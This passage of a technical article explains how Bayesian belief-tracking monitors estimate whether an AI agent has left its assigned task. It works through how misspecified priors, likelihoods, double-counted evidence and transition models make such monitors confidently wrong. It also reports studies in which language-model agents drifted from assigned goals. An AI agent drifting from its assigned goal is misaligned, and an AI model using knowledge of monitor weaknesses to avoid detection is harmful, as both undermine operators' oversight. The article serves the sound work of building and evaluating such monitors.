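# Monitoring AI agents by tracking beliefs when the monitor's model is wrong

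## What does a belief-tracking monitor compute, and what can be wrong in its model?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as reading files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. A monitor is a second program that reads those actions and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Operators most want to know whether the agent is still working on its assigned task or has started pursuing something else, but the log often doesn't record this. Some monitors therefore estimate the probability that the agent is pursuing something else and update that estimate after every action. This technique, called Bayesian filtering, is standard in engineering, with uses including radar tracking and speech recognition.

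The accuracy of the monitor's revised beliefs depends on its assumptions about how agents behave. If those assumptions are wrong, the calculation still produces probabilities, and a longer run can push them towards certainty in the wrong answer.

The *hidden state* is what the monitor must infer because it cannot observe it, here whether the agent is on task or off task. The *belief*, or posterior, is the set of probabilities the monitor assigns to the possible hidden states given the evidence so far. The *world model* is the set of assumptions used to compute the belief: the possible states, their starting probabilities (the prior), how the state changes from step to step, and how probable each observation is under each state.

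Many monitors keep no belief. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) lists "whether it keeps state" among the design choices for a monitor. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a monitor that keeps no state. After each message or tool call, a small language model sees only that action and returns a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. The system blocks the action if the score is 0.5 or higher. A classifier like this can catch an action that is damning by itself, but it will pass twenty actions that are each slightly odd, because it scores each one separately.

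### The filter

Belief trackers usually use a hidden Markov model as their world model. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a starting distribution over them, a table of transition probabilities, and a distribution over observations for each state. The paper argues that classifiers that learn directly from data, without an explicit model of the system, need many examples and tend to be less accurate than model-based monitors. The difficulty with model-based monitors, it says, is getting a model that is accurate enough. For AI agents, *ChainWatch* (2026) specifies a hidden Markov model that assigns each tool call to a stage of an attack.

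Two assumptions reduce the computation the monitor needs. The first is that the next state depends only on the present state. The second is that the present observation depends only on the present state, so once that state is known, earlier observations give no further information about the present observation. *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) shows that under these assumptions the monitor never has to reread the run. It repeats two steps, which take the same amount of computation each time.

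The first step predicts. Write $b_{t-1}(s')$ for the belief in state $s'$ after the previous action and $A(s',s)$ for the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$. The predicted belief is

$$\bar b_t(s)=\sum_{s'}A(s',s)\,b_{t-1}(s').$$

The second step corrects. Write $\ell_s(o_t)$ for the likelihood, the probability of the new observation $o_t$ if the state is $s$. The monitor multiplies each predicted belief by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

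$$b_t(s)=\frac{\ell_s(o_t)\,\bar b_t(s)}{\sum_{r}\ell_r(o_t)\,\bar b_t(r)}.$$

With two states there is a simpler way to write this. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, measured here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divisor cancels in the ratio, which leaves

$$\log\frac{b_t(\text{off})}{b_t(\text{on})}=\log\frac{\bar b_t(\text{off})}{\bar b_t(\text{on})}+\log\frac{\ell_{\text{off}}(o_t)}{\ell_{\text{on}}(o_t)}.$$

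Each action adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds. If the state never changes, the prediction step leaves the log-odds unchanged, so the log-odds after $t$ actions are the starting log-odds plus the sum of the $t$ log-likelihood ratios. Song, Li and Liu (2026) derive this form in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* for a filter that estimates, while a language model is still reasoning, whether its final answer will be right.

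### A monitor with two labels

Suppose a monitor labels each action of a coding agent "ordinary" or "unusual" and has no other information. This is its observation model:

| Label | Probability if on task | Probability if off task | Change in log-odds towards off task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 40% | −0.56 |
| Unusual | 30% | 60% | +0.69 |

Suppose the agent's goal is fixed for the whole run and the monitor starts at even odds. If the first action is unusual, the products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for off task and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for on task. They total 0.45, so the belief in off task is 0.30/0.45, or 67%. If the next action is ordinary, the products are 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.23, and the belief falls to 53%. An unusual action only doubles the odds that the agent is off task, so a classifier that used these labels and started from even odds on every action would never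 exceed 67%.

These small changes add up over a run. If the model is right and the agent is on task, 70% of its actions move the log-odds 0.56 nats towards on task and 30% move them 0.69 nats the other way. The average is 0.7 × 0.56 − 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.18 nats per action towards the truth. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of labels. At that rate, the monitor needs about 25 actions to reach odds of 99 to 1, which is 4.6 nats. For an off-task agent, the average is 0.19 nats and the monitor needs about 24 actions. Individual runs vary widely around these averages. After 25 actions, about 4% of on-task agents have by chance produced 12 or more unusual actions, and the monitor still rates them as more likely to be off task.

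Allowing the goal to change can limit how confident the monitor becomes that the agent is on task. Suppose the monitor assumes that an on-task agent has a 2% chance of going off task at each action and never returns. If the monitor starts with a 1% belief that the agent is off task, the prediction step raises that belief to about 3% before the monitor sees the next action. Even an unbroken series of ordinary actions cannot bring the belief below about 2.7%, so the monitor never reaches odds of 99 to 1 that the agent is on task.

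### Where the world model can go wrong

The monitor's list of possible states may not include the true one. For example, an agent can be stuck while still pursuing its assigned task. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of language-model agents that carry out investigations, describes failures in which agents restarted a conversation for no good reason, continued without asking about an ambiguity, or stopped before the task was complete. A monitor with only two states must divide its belief between "on task" and "off task", and a stuck agent's odd behaviour will tend to raise its belief in "off task".

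Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, reports a similar result from finance. A language model estimated which of five regimes the stock market was in, and it gave the state labelled "Crisis" an average belief of 55%, although that state occurred 33% of the time. Dixon attributes this to "Crisis" having become a catch-all for several kinds of uncertainty that had no state of their own. The evidence is thin because Dixon had to infer the true regimes afterwards from market returns, and because the sample was probably only about 18 monthly decisions, since the reported frequencies are all multiples of one eighteenth.

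A monitor's model can include every relevant state and still assign the wrong probabilities to observations. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps without progress in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. By these figures, repetition was weak evidence of success (0.19 nats), but a monitor designed on the assumption that repetition signals trouble would count it as evidence of failure. Failing at a task differs from abandoning it, so these figures don't directly apply to judging whether an agent is on task, but a monitor could make the same kind of mistake there. For example, an agent debugging an unfamiliar system may take "unusual" actions half the time and be entirely on task.

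The filter also adds up log-likelihood ratios as if each action were independent evidence. Suppose an agent runs a command, the command fails, and the agent retries it twice. The monitor counts three unusual actions, each of which doubles the odds, and moves from even odds to 8 to 1. If the retries followed automatically from the first attempt, the evidence justifies only 2 to 1. Step repetition was the most common failure across all the models in the same study. Song and colleagues' filter has the same problem because each observation summarises the whole text so far, so successive observations overlap heavily. They call their model "a misspecified monitoring model" but still use it.

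A wrong transition model causes errors when the agent changes. In the two-label example, 100 on-task actions leave the log-odds about 18 nats in favour of the agent being on task. If the agent then goes off task and the monitor assumes a fixed goal, the belief takes about 96 more actions to return to even odds.

Including a switching probability helps, but experiments suggest that no single value is right. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The models were instructed to maximise profit but faced pressure to favour low emissions instead. All the newer models tested kept to the goal for 30 steps, with minor fluctuations. When the same models took over a run in which an older model had already drifted, several continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. The chance of leaving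 the task therefore depended on what was already in the agent's context, and the chance of returning depended on the model. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the simulation, found evidence that agents become more prone to copying patterns as the context lengthens, and that this contributes to drift. A constant switching probability would then be too high early in a run, too low late in it, or both.

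Finally, the prior can be wrong. Even starting odds make the arithmetic easy but are unrealistic for deployed agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs over five months, and that about 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most one run in 10,000, though the count leaves out anything the monitor missed. In the two-label example, an on-task agent opens with three unusual actions 2.7% of the time. Across ten million on-task runs, a monitor starting from even odds would therefore report an 89% belief in off task for 270,000 of them. If it started from one in 10,000, it would report 0.08% after the same three actions.

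### Why more data repairs the prior and not the likelihood

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). Jewson adds that more data reduce the prior's influence but generally do not help with a misspecified likelihood.

The monitor's log-odds are its prior log-odds plus a sum of log-likelihood ratios, so an error in the prior enters once, while an error in the likelihood enters with every action. If two monitors with the same correct likelihood follow an off-task agent, one starting from even odds and the other from one in 10,000, their log-odds will always differ by 9.2 nats. But both sums rise by about 0.19 nats per action, and after 100 actions both beliefs are typically above 99.99%, where the difference no longer matters. An error in the likelihood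 that averages 0.1 nats per action reaches 10 nats by the hundredth action and keeps growing. It may do little harm if it pushes the belief toward the truth or is too small to outweigh the real evidence, but more data will not remove it.

The theoretical results are somewhat more favorable when the hidden state keeps changing. Control theorists call a filter *stable* if, given the right model and a wrong starting belief, it converges on the belief it would have reached from the right start. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) sets out the conditions for stability. An important one here is that the starting belief must not assign zero probability to anything that can actually happen, because multiplying zero by a likelihood leaves zero. Leaving out the true hypothesis amounts to giving it a prior of zero, so it is one of the errors that data cannot correct.

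Stability says nothing about a filter that runs the wrong model, a distinction that *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) also draws. Chigansky and van Handel (2007), in *Model robustness of finite state nonlinear filtering over the infinite time horizon*, treated both problems together, for a state that switches among finitely many values in continuous time and observations blurred by white noise. They bounded the expected squared distance between the wrong filter's belief and the right one by a sum of three terms, proportional to the errors in the prior, the observation model and the transition model. In the long run the first term drops out:

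$$\text{long-run error}\;\le\;C_2\times(\text{observation-model error})+C_3\times(\text{transition-model error}).$$

The two remaining terms in the bound persist but do not grow with time. The filter makes a small new error at every moment, but the effect of old errors decays exponentially, so the total error stays bounded. The theorem requires that, both in reality and in the monitor's model, every state have positive starting probability and every switch between states be possible. It therefore does not cover a monitor that assumes a fixed goal, whose errors can accumulate without limit.

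### Calibration and ranking

A monitor's probabilities can be good in two separate senses. The first is *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when the monitor reports an 80% chance that the agent is off task, the agent should be off task about 80% of the time. If the world model is correct, including the prior, the filter's beliefs are calibrated automatically. The second is *ranking*. A monitor ranks well if it tends to assign higher off-task probabilities to off-task runs than to on-task runs, whatever the numbers are. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen off-task run scores above a randomly chosen on-task one, with ties counted as half.

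Neither calibration nor good ranking implies the other. A monitor that reports the base rate for every run is perfectly calibrated but can't rank the runs. If a calibrated monitor that starts from even odds counts every action twice, all its log-odds double, so a belief of 80% becomes 94% and one of 20% becomes 6%. The order of the runs and the AUROC stay the same, but the stated probabilities are too extreme. An operator who sends the most suspicious 1% of runs to human reviewers would still send the same runs, but one who shuts agents down at 90% would stop many whose probability should have been 80%.

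The change does affect measures of probability quality. The most common is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Song and colleagues tested their simplest filter on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It improved the Brier score by 0.18 over a moving average of the same signal, but its AUROC was 0.11 below that of the best simple baseline.

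## When does a wrong model make a monitor confidently wrong?

Suppose first that the hidden state never changes, so the agent is either on task or off task for the whole run. The monitor's log-odds are then a running sum, and in a long run the average of the terms determines which hypothesis the monitor favours. If the average favours the true hypothesis, a wrong model can make the monitor slower or less well calibrated, but it still reaches the right answer. If the average favours a false hypothesis, the monitor tends to become more confident in it with every action.

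### The closest hypothesis wins

Write $p(o)$ for the probability with which the agent really produces observation $o$, and $\ell_h(o)$ for the probability that the monitor assumes under hypothesis $h$. The KL divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

$$D(p\,\|\,\ell_h)=\sum_o p(o)\log\frac{p(o)}{\ell_h(o)}.$$

It is zero if the hypothesis matches the agent exactly and positive otherwise. When the monitor compares two hypotheses, the true probabilities in the numerator cancel, and the average change in log-odds per observation is the difference between the two divergences:

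$$\text{average change towards off task}=D(p\,\|\,\ell_{\text{on}})-D(p\,\|\,\ell_{\text{off}}).$$

If the observations are independent, the sum grows at this rate in the long run, and the belief moves to whichever hypothesis is closer to the truth. Neither divergence has to be zero, so the belief can move to a false hypothesis if the other one is further from the truth.

Berk (1966) studied the general case in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the belief eventually lies within a set of hypotheses that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, what the prior allows, and the actual distribution of the observations. According to Jewson, Berk and later authors established that Bayesian inference with a wrong model learns the parameter value closest to the truth in KL divergence.

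The monitor with two labels predicts 30% unusual actions from an on-task agent and 60% from an off-task one. Suppose an honest agent receives an unfamiliar task, and half its actions look unusual. Its behaviour lies 0.087 nats from the on-task hypothesis and 0.020 nats from the off-task one, so the log-odds drift towards "off task" by 0.067 nats per action. The table of log-likelihood ratios gives the same figure (0.5 × 0.693 − 0.5 × 0.560 = 0.067). After 100 actions, 50 of them unusual, a monitor that started at even odds gives odds of about 790 to 1 that the agent has left its task.

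Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) worked through a case with the same numbers in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*. Their model allows only two coins, which land heads 30% and 60% of the time, but the real coin is fair. The model's predictions, averaged over all possible sequences of tosses, are close to the truth after a few tosses and then move towards 60%. A belief of two-thirds in the 60% coin would predict heads exactly half the time, but Bayes' rule does not keep the belief there. Likelihoods multiply with each toss, so the ratio between the two hypotheses grows exponentially. Müller and colleagues found the same deterioration when they fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible method for fitting curves, to data from a function with a sudden step.

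How wrong the model has to be depends on where the two hypotheses lie. This is what happens to honest agents with different rates of unusual actions:

| Honest agent's rate of unusual actions | Average change towards off task (nats per action) | Typical odds after 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the model is right) | −0.184 | 96 million to 1 for on task |
| 40% | −0.059 | 350 to 1 for on task |
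| 45% | +0.004 | 1.5 to 1 for off task |
| 50% | +0.067 | 790 to 1 for off task |
| 60% | +0.192 | 220 million to 1 for off task |

The drift changes direction at a rate of 44.7%. Below that rate, the monitor still reaches the right answer, but at 40% it needs about 79 actions to reach odds of 99 to 1, compared with 25 when the model is right. Agents with rates of 44% and 46% would be hard to tell apart by eye, but given enough actions, the monitor becomes certain that the first is on task and the second is off task.

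Chance matters a good deal in short runs. For honest agents with a 50% rate, the monitor's belief in "off task" exceeds 99% after 100 actions in about 62% of runs, and its belief in "on task" exceeds 99% in about 4%. After 400 actions, the monitor wrongly puts "off task" above 99% in about 96% of runs. A realistic prior delays this error but doesn't prevent it. If the monitor starts with a one in 10,000 probability of "off task", its belief drifts to even odds after about 138 actions and to 99 to 1 after about 207.

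Rare events can also determine which hypothesis is closest. Jewson notes that the KL-closest parameter is sensitive to the tails of the model, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Suppose the monitor has a third label for actions that touch stored passwords, and assumes that on-task agents do this once in a million actions and off-task agents once in a thousand. Each such action adds 6.9 nats towards off task, as much as ten unusual actions. If an honest agent is repairing a login system, 3% of its actions might touch passwords while the other 97% fit the on-task hypothesis exactly. The average change per action is 0.03 × 6.9 − 0.97 × 0.184, or about 0.03 nats towards off task, so the monitor would eventually become certain that the honest agent is off task.

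### Two hypotheses that are equally bad

When two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the monitor's belief usually moves away from even odds, even though the evidence favours neither hypothesis on average. Suppose a monitor assumes that on-task agents edit configuration files in 20% of their actions and off-task agents in 80%, while the actual agent does so in 50%. Each action moves the log-odds by 1.39 nats, up or down with equal probability. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk, and their typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of actions.

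After 100 actions, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 13.9 nats, or odds of about a million to one. The monitor's belief in one of the two hypotheses exceeds 99% in 76% of runs, and in about 98% of runs after 10,000 actions. Which hypothesis it favours is random. If two such monitors each read a different 100 actions by the same agent, both would exceed 99% about 58% of the time, and in half of those cases they would favour opposite hypotheses.

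The belief never settles either, because the walk keeps crossing back over zero. Berk allowed for this, since the asymptotic carrier can contain more than one hypothesis. An example in the paper shows that the belief need not converge to any limiting distribution.

### Evidence counted more than once

A model can describe each action correctly and still fail when it combines them. Just as counting every action twice doubles the log-odds of a monitor that starts at even odds, counting every action $k$ times gives

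$$\text{reported log-odds}=k\times\text{correct log-odds}.$$

Counting each action more than once doesn't change which hypothesis the monitor favours, but it makes chance runs of bad luck look like strong evidence. Suppose an on-task agent takes 25 actions and fits the monitor's model exactly. If the monitor counts each action once, it ends up assigning more than 99% probability to "off task" in about 0.2% of runs. If it counts each action three times, this happens in about 1.7% of runs. Correct counting guarantees that this happens in at most about 1% of runs, but repeated counting removes that guarantee. When the agent is on task, the correctly counted likelihood ratio in favour of "off task" averages 1, so it can exceed 99 in at most one run in 99.

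The damage is greater when some actions are copied more than others. Suppose an agent automatically retries every failed command twice and the monitor labels all three attempts unusual. An on-task agent still has an unusual first attempt 30% of the time, as the model assumes, but each one now counts three times while an ordinary action counts once. The average change per distinct action is 0.3 × 3 × 0.693 − 0.7 × 0.560, or 0.23 nats towards off task. After 25 distinct actions, the odds are about 330 to 1 that the agent is off task, even though it is on task. The repeated counting reverses the direction of the drift because retries raise the share of unusual labels in the log from 30% to 56%.

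### Credible intervals that are too narrow

Besides choosing between hypotheses, some monitors estimate a number, such as an agent's rate of unusual actions. They might report a 95% credible interval, a range that contains 95% of the monitor's belief. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is a standard reason to trust such intervals. If the model is correct and some regularity conditions hold, the belief after many observations is approximately a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate (the value under which the data are most probable). Its spread matches how much that estimate varies from one sample to another, so a 95% credible interval contains the true value in about 95% of samples.

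Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version for wrong models in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012). The belief is still approximately normal, but the estimate at its centre now approaches the KL-closest value, and the spread of the belief no longer matches the estimate's real variation. Write $V$ for the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the KL-closest value and $\Lambda$ for the average of its squared slope. For $n$ observations,

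$$\text{variance of the belief}\approx\frac{V^{-1}}{n},\qquad \text{variance of the estimate}\approx\frac{V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}}{n}.$$

Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich formula. If the model is correct, $V$ and $\Lambda$ are equal and the two variances agree. Otherwise they generally differ, and a credible interval can be too narrow or too wide. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, point out that the actual coverage of a 95% interval can fall arbitrarily far below 95%.

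A monitor can be confidently wrong when it treats copied evidence as independent. Suppose a log contains 100 distinct actions, each recorded four times, and half of them are unusual. A monitor that treats all 400 entries as independent reports a rate of 50%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.9 percentage points. But the estimate is based on only 100 actions, so its standard deviation is 5 points, not the 2.5 the monitor assumes, and the interval contains the true rate only about 67% of the time. With 25 copies of each action, that figure would be about 30%. A longer log with the same rate of copying would narrow the interval without improving its coverage.

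The KL-closest value may also be the wrong thing to estimate. Wu and Martin note that it generally has no real-life interpretation, although some models do recover useful features of the truth, such as the mean. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) shows how much a model can miss while getting the mean right. With enough data, a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution fitted to non-Gaussian data has the correct mean and standard deviation. In the fitted distribution, a value at least six standard deviations from the mean occurs about twice in a billion observations. Other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation produce such values as often as once in 36, about 14 million times as often. The paper calls this comparison "almost perversely extreme", since it would quickly become clear that such data are not Gaussian, but adds that a distribution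 with a Gaussian-looking middle and fatter tails is harder to detect. A monitor that looks for rare, damaging actions depends on those tails.

### When the belief does not reach the closest hypothesis

Berk's result depends on conditions that can fail when the list of hypotheses is infinite. The monitor's belief may then never concentrate even near the closest hypothesis, however much data arrives.

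*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford) constructs a problem in which this happens. The learner chooses among an infinite list of rules, each of which assigns one of two labels to an example. One good rule errs on a fraction $\mu$ of examples. The rest are bad rules, each of which errs on a larger fraction $\mu'$. All the bad rules are right on "easy" examples. In the simplest version, each bad rule guesses at random on "hard" examples, which make up a fraction $2\mu'$ of the total. The Bayesian model is wrong because it assumes that a rule errs equally often on every kind of example.

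After $m$ examples, about $2\mu' m$ of them are hard, and any given bad rule has guessed all of those correctly with probability about $2^{-2\mu' m}$. The list is infinite, so some rule among roughly the first $2^{2\mu' m}$ has a perfect record. The priors in the theorem decline slowly along the list, and a rule that far down loses only about $2\mu' m$ bits of log-probability for its position. Meanwhile the good rule has made mistakes, which cost it about $mH(\mu)$ bits, where

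$$H(\mu)=-\mu\log_2\mu-(1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu).$$

The lucky rule therefore wins whenever $2\mu'$ is less than $H(\mu)$. On new examples it errs at its usual rate $\mu'$, and once its errors accumulate, another rule with a better record replaces it. This happens at every sample size.

The gap is largest when the good rule errs 20% of the time. $H(\mu)$ is then 0.72 bits, and the Bayesian learner's error rate can stay arbitrarily close to 36%, about 16 percentage points above the good rule's. Grünwald and Langford also proved an upper limit: averaged over a long sequence, the Bayesian learner's error rate is at most $H(\mu)$. If the good rule errs 5% of the time, the learner's error rate can stay at about 14% and cannot average more than about 29%. A different learner, which picks the rule with the smallest value of a standard bound on its error rate, approaches the good rule's error rate on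 the same problem, so the data contain enough information to find the good rule.

That construction is artificial. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) looked for the same problem in ordinary regression, predicting a number $Y$ from a number $X$. In one experiment, they tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they drew $X$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and set $Y$ to random noise around zero. On tails, they set both to exactly zero. The best prediction is therefore always $Y=0$. The learner could choose among polynomials from degree 0 (a constant) to degree 50, and its prior gave substantial weight to the constant. It wrongly assumed that the noise had the same size everywhere, when the points at zero had none.

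With 100 data points, about 50 of them at zero, the standard Bayesian fit followed the noise and predicted badly. The fit was very good when it used only the points with noise, for which the model was correct. The points at zero did harm even though they lay exactly on the right curve. As the sample grew, the belief moved to more and more complex models.

Grünwald and van Ommen explain this by noting that a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, which can behave quite unlike any one of them. An average of many wavy curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere can imitate noise that is small at zero and larger elsewhere, which no single curve in the model can do. The average therefore gives the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis does, an effect they call hypercompression. Bayes' rule favors this higher probability even though the predictions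 of $Y$ itself get worse. Giving the likelihood less weight repaired the fit in this experiment.

They showed the effect in simulation but did not prove it, and they say further study is needed to determine whether similar things happen in real-world data. When they replaced the growing series of models with a single large but finite one, the belief eventually settled on the best hypothesis, but only after far more data than a correct model would need. A monitor watching a run of a few hundred actions could reach the end of the run before its belief settles this way.

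### When concentration is safe

A short, fixed list of hypotheses avoids the failure that Grünwald and Langford constructed. If the observations are independent and one hypothesis is strictly closest to the truth, the law of large numbers makes the belief concentrate on it, provided it started with a positive probability. A long finite list only delays this concentration. With a million bad rules, each wrong 36% of the time, the expected number that have made no errors falls below one after 31 examples.

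Larger models need extra conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the belief concentrates near the KL-closest hypotheses at a speed that depends on two conditions. The entropy condition limits how rich the model can be, and the prior-mass condition requires enough prior probability near the closest hypotheses. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for the belief to converge on a single point and showed that exponential models, which include coin tosses and Gaussian distributions, behave well under mild assumptions. Grünwald and van Ommen stress that the conditions for wrong models are substantially stronger than those for correct ones.

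Including mixtures of the model's distributions in the model also helps because, as Wu and Martin explain, hypercompression requires that some mixture can fall outside the model. In the two-coin example, this would mean allowing every rate between 30% and 60%, and the belief would then concentrate on the true rate of 50%. A monitor would correctly estimate that half the agent's actions are unusual, but somebody would still have to answer the operator's question of whether an agent with that rate is on task.

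The kind of data also matters. Owhadi and colleagues report that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, meaning that small errors in the model lead to small errors in the conclusion. Their example is a bag of 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn from the bag lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the trick coin is 91%, and miscounting the fair coins as 99 barely changes that figure.

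The same authors found that two people with arbitrarily close models can reach opposite conclusions from the same continuous data. A continuous model gives a vanishingly small probability to any precise set of readings, so a tiny change to the model that makes those readings more probable under one conclusion can outweigh everything else. This is the worst case over all small changes, and an ordinary modelling error may be less harmful. The result is still some reason to prefer a monitor that sorts actions into a few labels over one that fits a density to hundreds of continuous features.

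These conditions ensure only that the belief reaches the closest hypothesis. They all hold for the honest agent with a 50% rate. There are two hypotheses, two labels and independent observations, and the monitor converges as the theory predicts. It is wrong because the closest hypothesis gives the wrong answer to the operator's question.

### When the hidden state can change

A monitor that allows the goal to change cannot accumulate evidence without limit. Suppose it assumes that the agent switches between on task and off task, in either direction, with probability $s$ at each action. The prediction step turns a belief $b$ in "off task" into $b(1-s)+(1-b)s$. Even if $b$ is 1, the result is only $1-s$, so for both hypotheses

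$$\text{predicted odds}\le\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

The limit on the odds is 49 to 1 at a switching probability of 2%, 9 to 1 at 10%, and 999 to 1 at 0.1%. The correction step can then raise the odds further by the strength of one observation. In the two-label example, an unusual action doubles the odds. At a switching probability of 2%, even an unbroken series of unusual actions never raises the belief in "off task" above about 98%.

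A monitor that assumes a fixed goal becomes certain that the honest agent, half of whose actions are unusual, is off task. If the monitor instead assumes a 2% switching probability, its belief fluctuates, favouring "off task" about 70% of the time by a rough calculation that treats the log-odds as a continuous random motion. The monitor is still biased against the agent, but its belief moves back towards "on task" after a run of ordinary actions, and its confidence never exceeds 98%.

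The limit also helps the monitor detect a real change. After 100 on-task actions, the fixed-goal monitor needed about 96 off-task actions to return to even odds. The monitor with a 2% switching probability needs about 11 if each action provides average evidence, even when it starts with the highest confidence in "on task" that its labels allow. The drawback is that it can never become very confident in either conclusion, so an alarm set at a 99% belief that the agent is off task would never sound, however blatant the series of unusual actions.

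The protection depends on the monitor's model allowing switches in both directions. If the monitor assumes that an off-task agent never returns, the limit applies only to its confidence that the agent is on task. Every prediction step then pushes the log-odds at least another 0.02 nats towards "off task". For the honest agent, the drift rises from 0.067 to at least 0.087 nats per action, and the typical odds that the monitor assigns to "off task" after 100 actions rise from 790 to 1 to about 6,000 to 1 or more. The assumption therefore makes false accusations worse, even though it looks cautious.

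### How far a wrong filter can stray

Results on filter stability bound how far the monitor's belief can be from the belief that the right model would give. Earlier bounds for finite stretches of time grew rapidly with their length, so they were of little use for a monitor that runs for a long time. Chigansky and van Handel proved a bound that holds for unlimited time and shrinks to zero as the wrong model approaches the right one. However, their theorem guarantees only that the constants in the bound are finite and gives no simple formula for them.

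González, Akyıldız and colleagues (2026), in *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification*, derived a bound that is easier to calculate, for a filter with a wrong transition model and possibly a wrong prior. They measure error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any event. With two hidden states, this is simply the difference between the two beliefs in "off task". Let $a_t$ be the expected error after $t$ observations and $e$ the largest error that one wrong prediction can add. Let $C$ be the largest fraction of an existing error that survives a prediction and a correction. If updates do not increase the error on average,

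$$a_t\le C\,a_{t-1}+e.$$

An error made ten steps ago has shrunk by a factor of $C^{10}$, so the contributions form a geometric series. If $C$ is below one, the initial error dies out and the total satisfies

$$\text{long-run error}\le e\,(1+C+C^2+\cdots)=\frac{e}{1-C}.$$

Suppose an agent switches with probability 2% in each direction and the monitor assumes 3%. The two predictions then differ by at most 1 percentage point, so $e$ is 0.01. The real dynamics multiply any difference between beliefs by 1 − 2 × 0.02, or 0.96. If the observations contributed nothing, the theorem would guarantee only that this one-point error in the switching probability causes an error of at most 0.01/0.04, or 25 percentage points, in the belief.

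Informative observations tighten the bound. In the two-label example, one observation removes about 9% of a small error when the belief is near even odds. If that held at every step, $C$ would be 0.87 and the bound would be about 8 points, but an observation removes almost none of the error when the belief is near certainty. The bound can also be much larger than the actual error. If the labels carried no information, both filters would settle at 50% and the long-run error would be zero.

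The guarantee weakens as the agent changes its goal less often, unless the observations help. If the agent switches 20% of the time, $C$ is at most 0.6, and the same one-point error can shift the monitor's belief by at most 2.5 points. If the agent switches 1% of the time, $C$ can be as high as 0.98. If the monitor assumes 3% for that agent, $e$ is 0.02 and the bound is 1, which any two beliefs satisfy.

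Updates do not always meet the requirement that they not increase the error on average, because two filters that receive the same observation can move apart. The requirement always holds with two hidden states and a correct observation model, but it may fail with more states. González and colleagues give numerical examples with Gaussian beliefs. In one, the correct prediction has a variance of 1 and the wrong one is off-centre by two standard deviations. If the wrong prediction is also far too confident, with a variance of 0.1, an update increases the total variation distance by 0.004 on average. If its variance is 1, the distance falls by 0.16, and if its variance is 2, by 0.26. They proved that in this one-dimensional setting, the average update never increases the distance if the wrong prediction's variance is at least as large as the correct one's, however wrong its centre. A filter therefore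 recovers more reliably when it is too uncertain than when it is too confident.

The bound assumes that the observation model is correct. González and colleagues call this assumption natural when an engineer can calibrate a sensor more accurately than they can model the system's dynamics. For example, a technician can calibrate radar by pointing it at a target whose position is known. A monitor of language-model agents rarely has a comparable reference. Its observation model is an estimate of how often on-task and off-task agents produce each kind of action, and those frequencies vary with the task, the tools and the underlying language model.

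Kleptsyna and Veretennikov (2018), in *On robustness of discrete time optimal filters*, work in discrete time and allow both parts of the model to be wrong. Their error bound is also proportional to the size of the modelling error, for all time. They allow an unbounded state space but require every observation to have only a small influence on the belief, a condition they note fails for Gaussian noise. They describe their conditions as "rather strict".

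An observation-model error can also be much larger at each step than a transition error. Suppose that on the unfamiliar task, an on-task agent produces 50% unusual actions and an off-task agent produces 60%, but the monitor still assumes 30% for the on-task agent. From even odds, one unusual action should raise the belief in "off task" to 55%, but the monitor raises it to 67%. That single action adds an error of 12 points, compared with at most 1 point from the wrong switching probability. Frequent switching would still make old errors fade, but each new action would add another of the same kind.

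## How far does discounting the evidence help?

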